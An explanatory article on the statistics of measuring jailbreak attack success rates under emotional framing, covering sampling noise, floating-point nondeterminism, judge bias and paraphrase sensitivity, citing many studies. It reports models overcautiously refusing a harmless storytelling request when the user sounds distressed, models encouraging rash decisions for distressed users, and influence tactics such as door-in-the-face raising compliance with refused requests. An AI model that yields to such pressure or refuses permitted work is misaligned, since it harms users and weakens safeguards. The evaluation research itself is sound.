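# Run-to-run variance and paraphrase sensitivity in measured attack success rates under emotional framing

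## What does an attack success rate under emotional pressure measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests, or of attempts, that a judge marks as successful in getting a language model to break its rules. To measure it, testers send the model requests it should refuse, label each reply as refusal or compliance, and report the percentage labelled compliance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers routinely use ASRs to claim that one model is safer than another or that a mitigation worked. An ASR under emotional pressure is the same percentage for requests to which testers have added distress, guilt, urgency, affection or a similar appeal without changing the factual content.

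*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places either a calm or a distressed short opening statement before the same request. One request asked how to construct a fictional narrative that resembles a deception, which is harmless but close enough to the subject of lying that a cautious model might refuse. In the neutral version, the user first mentions calm thoughts. The emotional version opens with "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed." Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, answered the neutral version with storytelling advice but refused the emotional one and suggested a mental health professional.

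Here the emotion kept the user from getting an answer. Most research has looked at the opposite case, where an emotional appeal gets a model to comply with a harmful request, but the outcomes are counted the same way.

### From the message to a percentage

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it should always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A seed is the number that starts the random draws, so a second run with the same seed and settings should reproduce the text, but in practice it may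 not. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that some replies to plain harmful requests differed between runs even under greedy decoding, probably because of small differences in floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors.

Emotion shifts these probabilities before any of the reply exists. Miao and colleagues picked two equal-sized sets of tokens, one typical of refusals and one of compliant openings, and computed for the first token of the reply

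M = log(total weight on refusal tokens) − log(total weight on compliance tokens).

M is the log odds of a refusing start. The distressed openings raised it by an average of 0.73 on Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds. On Qwen3-8B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, they raised it by an average of 3.23, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 25. Refusal rates in the finished replies changed less. Qwen3-8B refused only 22.91% of the harmless requests in their distressed version, up from 6.25% in their calm version, presumably because a compliant start was so much more likely for most of them that it remained more likely even after a large change in the odds.

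Then a judge reads the reply. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases, or a second language model. Larsen used language models to sort each reply into refusal, partial compliance or compliance, so whoever computes the ASR must decide whether partial compliance counts as a success. Emotional messages make replies harder to sort. Miao and colleagues classified replies to 128 harmless requests in distressed form and counted 30 of Llama's as non-answers. That category includes replies that offer comfort without answering or explicitly refusing.

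If the judge marks 40 of 100 replies as compliant, the ASR is 40%. When each request gets one reply, this is both the share of requests that succeeded and the share of attempts that succeeded. The two shares can differ widely when each request gets several replies, depending on the rule for counting a success.

### The quantity behind the percentage

If a tester sends the same 100 messages again, the number of compliant replies might be 37 or 44, even though the model's probability of complying with each message hasn't changed. We write p(r, w) for the probability that a model, at fixed settings, complies with request r in wording w. The tester wants to know the average of p(r, w) over some population of requests and wordings. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of quantity the attack success probability and write it α. The ASR is an estimate of α from a limited number of draws.

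Chouldechova and colleagues compare measuring an attack success rate (ASR) to running a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages are correct for the patients in the trial, but to apply them to other patients, doctors have to specify which patients they mean and what counts as a good outcome. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues ask anyone reporting an ASR to specify the distribution of harmful requests, the criterion for success, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

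The idea of a population behind the test questions comes from ordinary statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool of similar ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which concerns only the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider pool, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST's *New Report* on that work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the latter must also account for chance in which questions were included.

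Those authors had general evaluations in mind. Emotional framing adds a second population, the wordings, and it is harder to say what belongs in it. Miao and colleagues wrote 48 pairs of openings in six styles, from plain statements of anxiety to descriptions of a knotted stomach. Another tester might write threats of self-harm, or flattery, and estimate a different average. Intensity matters too. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), the researchers gave models spoken harmful instructions with identical content and varied the emotion in the voice. Moderate intensity often carried the greatest risk, so a tester who recorded only extreme distress could miss the worst of it. (Whether written appeals follow the same pattern is a separate matter.)

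### Why the percentage moves

An ASR can change from one study to the next while the model stays exactly the same. The movement can come from:

- the requests, because another equally reasonable set would contain easier or harder ones;
- the wordings of the appeal, along with small matters such as the layout of the prompt;
- the random draws in sampling;
- the serving hardware and software;
- the judge, which may label the same reply differently on two readings.

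*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, the variation in scores due to the choice of questions, from prediction noise, the variation due to the generation of answers. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, which shrinks only with more questions.

The size of the sampling noise follows a short formula. Score a compliant reply as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let p be the chance of a 1. The average score is then p. With probability p the draw lands 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it lands p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

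p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This variance is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. If a model fulfils a hypothetical request 2% of the time in neutral wording and 40% of the time under an emotional framing, the variance of one draw rises about twelvefold, from 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An emotional framing that works on a model that usually refuses thus makes the measurement noisier, and a number of trials that was ample for the neutral version may be far too small for the emotional one. If the model already complies 60% of the time, an appeal that raises compliance to 95% makes the measurement less noisy.

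Over many draws the noise partly cancels. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the quantity it estimates, if one imagines running the study over and over. For n independent requests with one reply each, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of those imagined studies. With 40 compliant replies out of 100, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. Quadrupling the requests to 400 would halve its width. (For rates near zero this simple interval behaves badly, and other formulas do better.)

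Very different models can also have the same ASR. Suppose one model has a 0.2 probability of complying with each request, while another always complies with a fifth of requests and never with the rest. Both have an expected ASR of 20%. If we repeatedly test them on the same 100 requests, the first model's ASR varies between runs with a standard error of 4 percentage points, while the second's stays constant. If we draw 100 new requests for each run, both ASRs vary with a standard error of 4 points, but the second model's variation comes entirely from the choice of requests.

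This is why Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1, for an average of two thirds. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which raises the average to three quarters. This removes the sampling noise, but the score no longer estimates accuracy at temperature 1, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold.

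Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature changed individual requests' chances of success on real models, using 100 harmful requests without emotional framing. On the chat versions of Llama 2, the average chance that a single attempt succeeded stayed near 20% across decoding settings, except at the highest temperatures. But higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to a small value. This makes little difference to someone who sends a request once, but it greatly helps an attacker who tries fifty times.

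### Errors that more trials leave in place

All of this is random error, and more trials of the right kind reduce it. Systematic error shifts every trial in the same direction, so a larger study makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

A biased judge is the easiest case to calculate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it labels as successes by mistake. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give

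expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models have the same true α of 0.5 and the judge labels 80% of replies correctly for each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second.

The formula also applies to a single model's replies to neutral and emotional prompts. If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both kinds of reply, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the first pair of rates, true compliance of 2% and 40% would be measured as about 17% and 40%, reducing a 38-point effect to 23 points. If the judge mistakes warm, apologetic replies to distressed users for compliance more often than ordinary replies, the test can show an emotional effect where none exists.

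Faulty data collection can distort results just as much. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested whether six commercial models encourage rash decisions, such as leaving a stable job on thin evidence, more readily when the user is in distress. Two flagship models looked robust in the first round of data, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had used up its token allowance on reasoning and returned fragments with a median length of 46 characters, and some replies from GPT-5.5 were empty. More runs at the same settings would have repeated the error. When the team fixed the settings and collected the replies again, both models were susceptible.

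The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier benchmark and found one asking for tips on adult dating apps. They judged only one of ten prompts filed under political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine would raise a model's ASR without clearly violating that policy.

### High compliance and a large emotion effect

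The emotion effect is a model's compliance rate under emotional framing minus its compliance rate on the neutral version of the same requests. In the invented example, it is 40% − 2%, or 38 percentage points. The subtraction matters because a model that complies with nearly everything has a high ASR under emotional framing even if emotion has no effect on it.

Shin and colleagues' results show that the two properties don't always occur together. Their scores measure encouragement of a risky decision on a scale from 0 to 100, not attack success rates, but the subtraction is the same.

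| Model | Neutral | Distress | Emotion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash encouraged calm users far more than GPT-5.5 encouraged distressed ones. The middle column is more relevant to someone choosing a model for distressed users, while the last column helps answer whether emotion changes a model's behavior. Each model had only 18 conversations per condition, too few to trust the order of the two Gemini models in the last column.

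A judge's bias can also affect the difference between distressed and neutral conversations less than it affects the levels. When Shin and colleagues rescored everything with a second judge, the averages across models rose from 18.6 to 27.9 for neutral conversations and from 31.5 to 41.8 for distressed ones, but the difference rose only from 12.9 to 13.9. On a sample of 72 items, two human coders gave scores about 24 points higher than the first judge's, which is a good reason not to take the levels literally.

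Emotional framing can raise or lower the attack success rate. Qwen3-8B fulfilled 1.56% of Miao and colleagues' harmful requests in calm wording and 0.52% in distressed wording, a difference of a few replies at most. Influence techniques that don't use emotion show sharper reversals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had models refuse a large request before receiving a smaller version of it. Claude Opus 5 then answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly, while compliance fell for OpenAI's and Google's frontier models.

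The measured effect of emotion depends on the neutral version used for comparison. Distressed users tend to write at length, so Shin and colleagues spread the neutral facts over the same number of turns as the distressed conversation. If they had instead compared distress with a single plain message, which scored 12.2, the apparent effect would have been 19.3 points instead of 12.9. The coding test in *Under Pressure* (2026) doesn't match its messages this closely. Its calm follow-up message asks for the most truthful answer, while its pressure message says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable. If a model takes more shortcuts after the pressure message, the permission may explain the increase as well as the pressure does.

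## How much does the result change when the same message is sent again?

Testers measure an emotion effect by comparing replies to two different texts. Some difference could appear even if the texts were identical, because a model may refuse a request on one run and fulfil it on the next. The noise floor is how much the labels change when a tester sends the same text again. Zhou and colleagues found a noise floor of zero in a study of rewording, but several other studies have found label changes even at temperature 0.

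### How temperature acts on a close decision

Before the software picks a token, the model gives every candidate a score, or logit. The software divides each score z by the temperature T, exponentiates the result, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

Suppose the reply can open in only two ways, and the refusing token scores d higher than the complying one. The formula then reduces to

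p(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(d/T)).

With d = 2, the complying token has a probability of 11.9% at temperature 1 and 0.13% at temperature 0.3. This probability approaches 0 as the temperature does, so greedy decoding should always produce the refusal.

The table takes two requests, one that starts with a fairly firm refusal (d = 2) and one that starts as a close call (d = 0.5), and adds a hypothetical emotional appeal that lowers d by 0.73. Miao and colleagues measured an average shift of that size on Llama 3.1 8B, but toward refusal.

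| Temperature | Firm, neutral | Firm, emotional | Close, neutral | Close, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 15.9% | 68.3% |
| 0.7 | 5.4% | 14.0% | 32.9% | 58.1% |
| 1.0 | 11.9% | 21.9% | 37.8% | 55.7% |

Raising the temperature makes the emotion effect larger for the firm refusal and smaller for the close call. Two laboratories that test the same model with the same appeals could therefore report different emotion effects if one uses temperature 0 and the other uses temperature 1.

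The example treats the first token as decisive, which is roughly right for many refusals. Once the software has drawn "I can't", the model continues from those words, most likely with a refusal. Jordan cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who found safety behavior concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. But GPT-5 mini, for example, often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. So in Jordan's screening of 7,664 prompts, a search for such phrases counted 32.8% of its replies as refusals, while two judges agreed on a refusal in only 20.9%.

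### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply

Computers store logits with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that replies vary mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. A quiet server may split up a sum differently from a busy one, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Another common explanation is that the cores of a graphics processor work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable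 order. The paper argues that this is not the main cause, because repeating the same large matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same numbers each time.

The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The lab then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts this way took 42 seconds instead of 26.

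Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's preferred next token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, so at temperature 1 the top token was at most about 5% more likely than the second. Number format also mattered. In a separate comparison on the same model, the preferred token changed 320 times with bfloat16 (a coarse 16-bit format), 45 times with the finer float16, and never with 32-bit numbers.

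You can easily miss the problem if you check too few conditions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a greedily decoded Qwen3-8B reply that changed at token 58 when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together, but matched the original in batches of 32 and 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a model whose logits shifted at more than half of all positions for texts of 256 tokens and at none for texts of 512 tokens.

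Fixing the seed doesn't make replies more repeatable at temperature 0, because greedy decoding makes no random draws. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy replies can still differ between runs because of limited numerical precision. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes between seeding, which controls the draws, and batch-invariant serving, which controls the arithmetic. Above temperature 0, a tester needs both controls, because small shifts in probability can change which token a given draw selects, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes.

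Several later fixes build on the same diagnosis. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) added a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used serving program. Other methods keep the fast arithmetic and recompute only the tokens at risk of changing. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, one of these, MarginGate, had to check 18.56% of generation steps on Llama 3.1 8B. They instead trained small models to widen the gap between their top two logits. This reduced the share of diverging replies to school mathematics problems from 53.8% to 38.1%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Someone measuring an existing model's attack success rate can't use this fix, because it changes the model.

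Deterministic serving makes a result reproducible but not more representative. If a refusal and another reply score almost equally, and one order of floating-point addition favors the refusal, a batch-invariant server will return the refusal every time, while users of an ordinary server will sometimes get the other reply.

When the same message is sent again, most changes in the reply's text don't change whether it is labeled a refusal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests harmful requests in encoded form, 12% to 58% of greedy replies were identical character for character across runs, but the refusal label changed on 1.0% to 4.3% of items. These label changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The paper's overall measure, the harm gap, varied by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight runs per model.

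Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, deliberately varied the batch conditions while sending plain and jailbreak-style harmful prompts at temperature 0. On three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed. A single reviewer then checked 63 of the changed replies by hand and found a real change in behavior in only 17. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as something else, and the corrected rate was about 0.16%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases with and without batch-invariant routines, 22 labels changed on the standard server and none on the batch-invariant one, which is good evidence that batching caused the changes in those cases.

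These average rates are small, but they vary between models. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% under Kadadekar's automatic scoring. Models whose text changed more under batching also tended to have more label changes, with a correlation of 0.91.

### Larsen's 70,080 replies

Larsen measured repeat-to-repeat change in refusals in the most detail. He sent 876 plain harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. He ran each request at four temperatures with five seeds each, which produced 70,080 replies across the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, the five seeds are five repeats of the same run.

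The flip rate here is the share of requests for which the five labels were not all the same.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Qwen 3 8B's rate rises mostly between temperatures 0 and 0.3 and then stays almost flat, while Llama's keeps climbing. When Larsen pooled all 20 replies to each request, flip rates ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3.

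A flip rate depends on both the model and the number of repeats. If a request gets its less common label 5% of the time, two replies will disagree 9.5% of the time, but there will be a disagreement in 23% of sets of five replies and 64% of sets of twenty. This is one reason Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are so much higher than Kadadekar's. Larsen also used larger models and three labels instead of two, and nobody reviewed the changed labels by hand.

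Larsen's Safety Stability Index is less sensitive to a single odd reply. A request's index is the count of its most common label divided by the number of replies. One request for copyrighted content drew 11 partial answers, 7 full answers and 2 refusals, so its index was 11/20 = 0.55. The average index within one temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index over all 20 replies is below 0.8. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were unstable, depending on the model.

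At temperature 1, Llama's average index was 0.926, or 0.074 short of perfect agreement. That shortfall came entirely from the 23.6% of requests that flipped, so the average shortfall among them was 0.31 (0.074 divided by 0.236). A flipped request therefore typically had one or two dissenting replies out of five.

This lets us estimate roughly how far an ASR would move between runs. When one or two replies out of five differ from the rest, the usual estimate of the variance p(1 − p) is 0.2 or 0.3. Averaged over all requests, including the stable ones, the variance is about 0.06 for Llama at temperature 1. If every flip changed a failure to a success or the reverse, and all 876 requests were sent once, the ASR would have a run-to-run standard error of √(0.06/876), or 0.8 percentage points. With 100 requests it would be about 2.4 points, and the difference between a neutral and an emotional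 run of 100 requests, if both were equally noisy, would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. So the overall ASR can be fairly steady even with a flip rate near 24%, but the variation can still hide a small emotion effect in a small study.

Many flips were only between refusal and partial compliance, or between partial and full compliance. The average pooled flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

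The choice of requests affected the result even more. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that roughly 100 of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with few copyright requests would probably give a much lower flip rate. Larsen's averages therefore may not apply directly to a test of emotional appeals, which may use a very different mix of requests.

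A higher temperature also didn't mean more compliance, as the average compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that some replies had become too incoherent to help with the request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts gibberish as a model failure, so the same replies would raise its failure rate.

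### How much of the change comes from the judge?

If the judge gives identical replies different labels, the model's behavior hasn't changed. To find such cases, Larsen looked for requests whose five greedy replies were byte-identical. Any difference among the labels for those five replies must come from the judge.

Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical replies to each of 643 requests, and the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for one of those requests (0.2%). Qwen 2.5 7B gave five byte-identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge was inconsistent on 9 of them (5.8%). At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone.

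The true number could be much higher, because this check can't detect judge errors on replies whose text varied. If the judge had been inconsistent at the same 5.8% rate on all 876 requests, it alone would have produced about 51 flips. That estimate is rough, since replies that never vary may be easier or harder to label than the others. Larsen couldn't run the check for Gemma 3 or Qwen 3, so the share of their flips that came from the judge is unknown.

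Part of the inconsistency probably came from sampling by the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. A judge at temperature 0 should be more consistent, though for the reasons above it may still not be perfectly repeatable.

Changing the judge made a larger difference. Larsen also used Llama 3.1 70B to label the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, and it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. On the same Llama 3.1 8B replies, the pooled flip rate was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop doesn't measure judge error, because a model whose replies vary between runs also produces borderline replies on which careful judges might disagree.

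### What three samples can settle

Larsen recommends at least three replies per request when a benchmark pools replies from different temperatures. To get this number, he drew smaller samples from the Llama 3.1 8B replies, took the most common label in each, and checked how often it matched the most common label in the full set. The labels in this test came from the Llama judge.

| Replies drawn | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
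|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |

The full set was 20 replies in the pooled column and 5 in the others, so the values of 100% are true by construction.

The other values are somewhat inflated too, because the smaller samples are part of the set they're supposed to predict. If a model is equally likely to refuse or fulfil a request, a single reply would match an independently determined label half the time. But if that reply is one of the five that determine the label, it matches the majority 69% of the time on average. The agreement of a single reply with the full set is the same as the average stability index, since both give the chance that a randomly chosen reply carries the most common label.

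Three replies, then, are often enough to find the usual label for one request. To compare two models, however, the tester estimates a percentage over many requests. Labelling errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that percentage, but the noise from the choice of requests remains. Jordan calculated how the confidence interval for one effect on Claude Opus 5 would change with the number of requests and replies. With 60 requests, going from one reply per request to ten reduced the margin of error from 12.9 points to 8.6. With ten replies per request, going from 10 requests to 60 reduced it from 19.4 points to 8.7.

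Taking a majority vote also changes what the percentage measures. If a model has a 20% chance of complying with each request on a single attempt, the chance that at least two of three replies comply is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. A tester who labels each request by majority would therefore report about half the compliance rate for a user who tries once. Averaging the three labels instead would estimate that user's rate.

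### Larger and commercial models

Larsen's models are small by current standards, and larger ones might be steadier. The 2026 evidence from commercial models is mixed and hard to compare with his. Jordan took prompts that six commercial models had refused once, left out the clearly harmful ones, and sent each four more times at the provider's default settings. The share of prompts that drew both a refusal and a non-refusal was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5, 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 9% and 11% for the other three models.

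These figures depend heavily on how disagreements between the two judges are handled. Jordan's main rule discards replies on which they disagree. Under other defensible rules, the share for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, and Jordan warns against using the figures to rank the models. Still, it seems safe to conclude that current commercial models sometimes reverse a refusal when sent the same borderline prompt again.

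Even at temperature 0, a model on a commercial service can respond differently when the same message is sent again. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim about human genetics. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one date and 3 of 20 on another, and gave a score in the rest. This was a single prompt, perhaps an unusually borderline one, so it shows how unstable responses to one request can be but gives little evidence of how much responses vary on average.

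*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected replies from 13 models again on 262 prompts and found that overall refusal patterns were highly stable. Broadwater, however, tested models at several temperatures and found that those with similar scores after a few replies per prompt could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. The findings are compatible because each model's percentage can be stable even when differences between models appear only at another temperature or with more repeats.

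None of these studies measured the noise floor by repeating emotionally framed requests, so their rates are only a rough guide to emotional framing. Results may be less stable there. Within each of Larsen's models, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, and an appeal that weakens a firm refusal would raise the compliance rate. Larsen also found that requests of several sentences were somewhat less stable than shorter ones (a correlation of −0.21 in an exploratory analysis), and emotional appeals usually add sentences. But an appeal that makes a model refuse more firmly should reduce the noise. A tester can check by sending both the neutral and the emotional version several times under the same serving conditions, since a noise floor measured only on the neutral text may be wrong for the emotional one.

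## How much does the result change when only the wording changes?

Repeating the neutral and emotional versions of a request shows how much of the difference between them is noise, but it can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of rewording. Even an unemotional paraphrase can shift the result. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in their original wording and in a machine-made paraphrase. The paraphrase changed the share of unsafe replies by −5.1 to +1.6 percentage points, depending on the model. An emotion effect of 3 or 4 points, measured with one neutral and one emotional wording, could therefore come from the rewording alone.

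The studies in this section tested plain harmful requests, ambiguous or harmless ones, or ordinary exam-style questions. None used emotional framing, so their figures are only a guide to how much wording might matter in a test that does.

### Four kinds of change

For an invented request such as "Explain how to open a locked car without the key," rewording can mean anything from adding a space to asking a different question.

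| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | EXPLAIN: how to open a locked car, without the key |
| Paraphrase | Tell me how someone can get into a locked car when they have no key. |
| Translation or indirect phrasing | If someone had no key, how might they get into a locked car? |
| Softening | Why are some car locks less secure than others? |

Layout includes punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the order of the parts. For example, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) imitates careless typing by adding or removing spaces and randomly switching letters between upper and lower case. Unlike the other changes, softening changes what the user asks for, so a model that refuses the original and answers the softened version may be behaving correctly.

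It's hard to distinguish paraphrasing a request from softening it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote phrases from harmful requests at three levels. The lightest rewrite changed the words but kept the objects and actions. The next dropped conditions such as "legally", and the heaviest removed details such as a filing cabinet and kept only a general aim.

A paraphrase that seems harmless, such as replacing "exploit" with "weakness", may change the refusal rate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests with terms like "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of requests that the paper describes as equivalent but without such terms. Because the requests came from a real competition, the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

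Emotional appeals can also change the substance of a request. "I'm shaking, my dog is trapped in my car, how do I open it without the key?" adds fear but also a good reason for the request. If the model complies, that may be due to the reason rather than the fear. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by using openings that describe only the user's state of mind.

### Checking that the request survived

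The easiest way to check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning is a similarity score. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and kept a rewrite if its similarity to the original was at least 0.60 on a scale where 1 means identical. They also rejected rewrites that shared too many characters with the original, so that every version was a real rewording. But sentences on the same topic can score highly even when they ask for different things, such as how to pick a lock and how to make a lock harder to pick.

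People are better at checking paraphrases, but checking by hand takes more work. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had a person check about 5,000 GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrases of task instructions. The checker accepted 90% in one collection and 84% in another. Newer models probably write better paraphrases, but a tester who skips the check can't know how many are wrong.

Many researchers now rely on a language model to check whether a rewrite keeps the intent of the original. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which approved 91.9% of the paraphrases and 93.8% of the Chinese translations, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions, some of which had become abstract enough to be harmless. The same model also judged the replies, so a systematic error could affect both steps. Using a different judge for one of them would reduce that risk.

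Even careful checks of a benchmark can miss its paraphrases. For the benchmark in *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each task, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four students then checked. GPT-5.4 also wrote four paraphrases of each ambiguous version, but only after the main automatic checks, and the students were not asked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning.

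### What research on prompt format found first

Researchers first studied how wording affects accuracy on ordinary tasks. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout, such as the capital letters in a label or the separator after it. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 classification tasks and compared the accuracy of the best and worst layouts. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the largest they observed was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Ten random layouts will usually miss the best and worst possible ones, so the full differences were probably larger.

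Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one layout, the other model led by at least 2 points in another layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. More questions would have made each measurement more precise but would not have shown that the lead depended on the layout.

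Mizrahi and colleagues found similar effects when they paraphrased instructions. T0pp ranked first of 11 models on a task with one wording and ninth with another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. A wording that suits one model may therefore put another at a disadvantage, so using the same wording for every model doesn't make the comparison fair.

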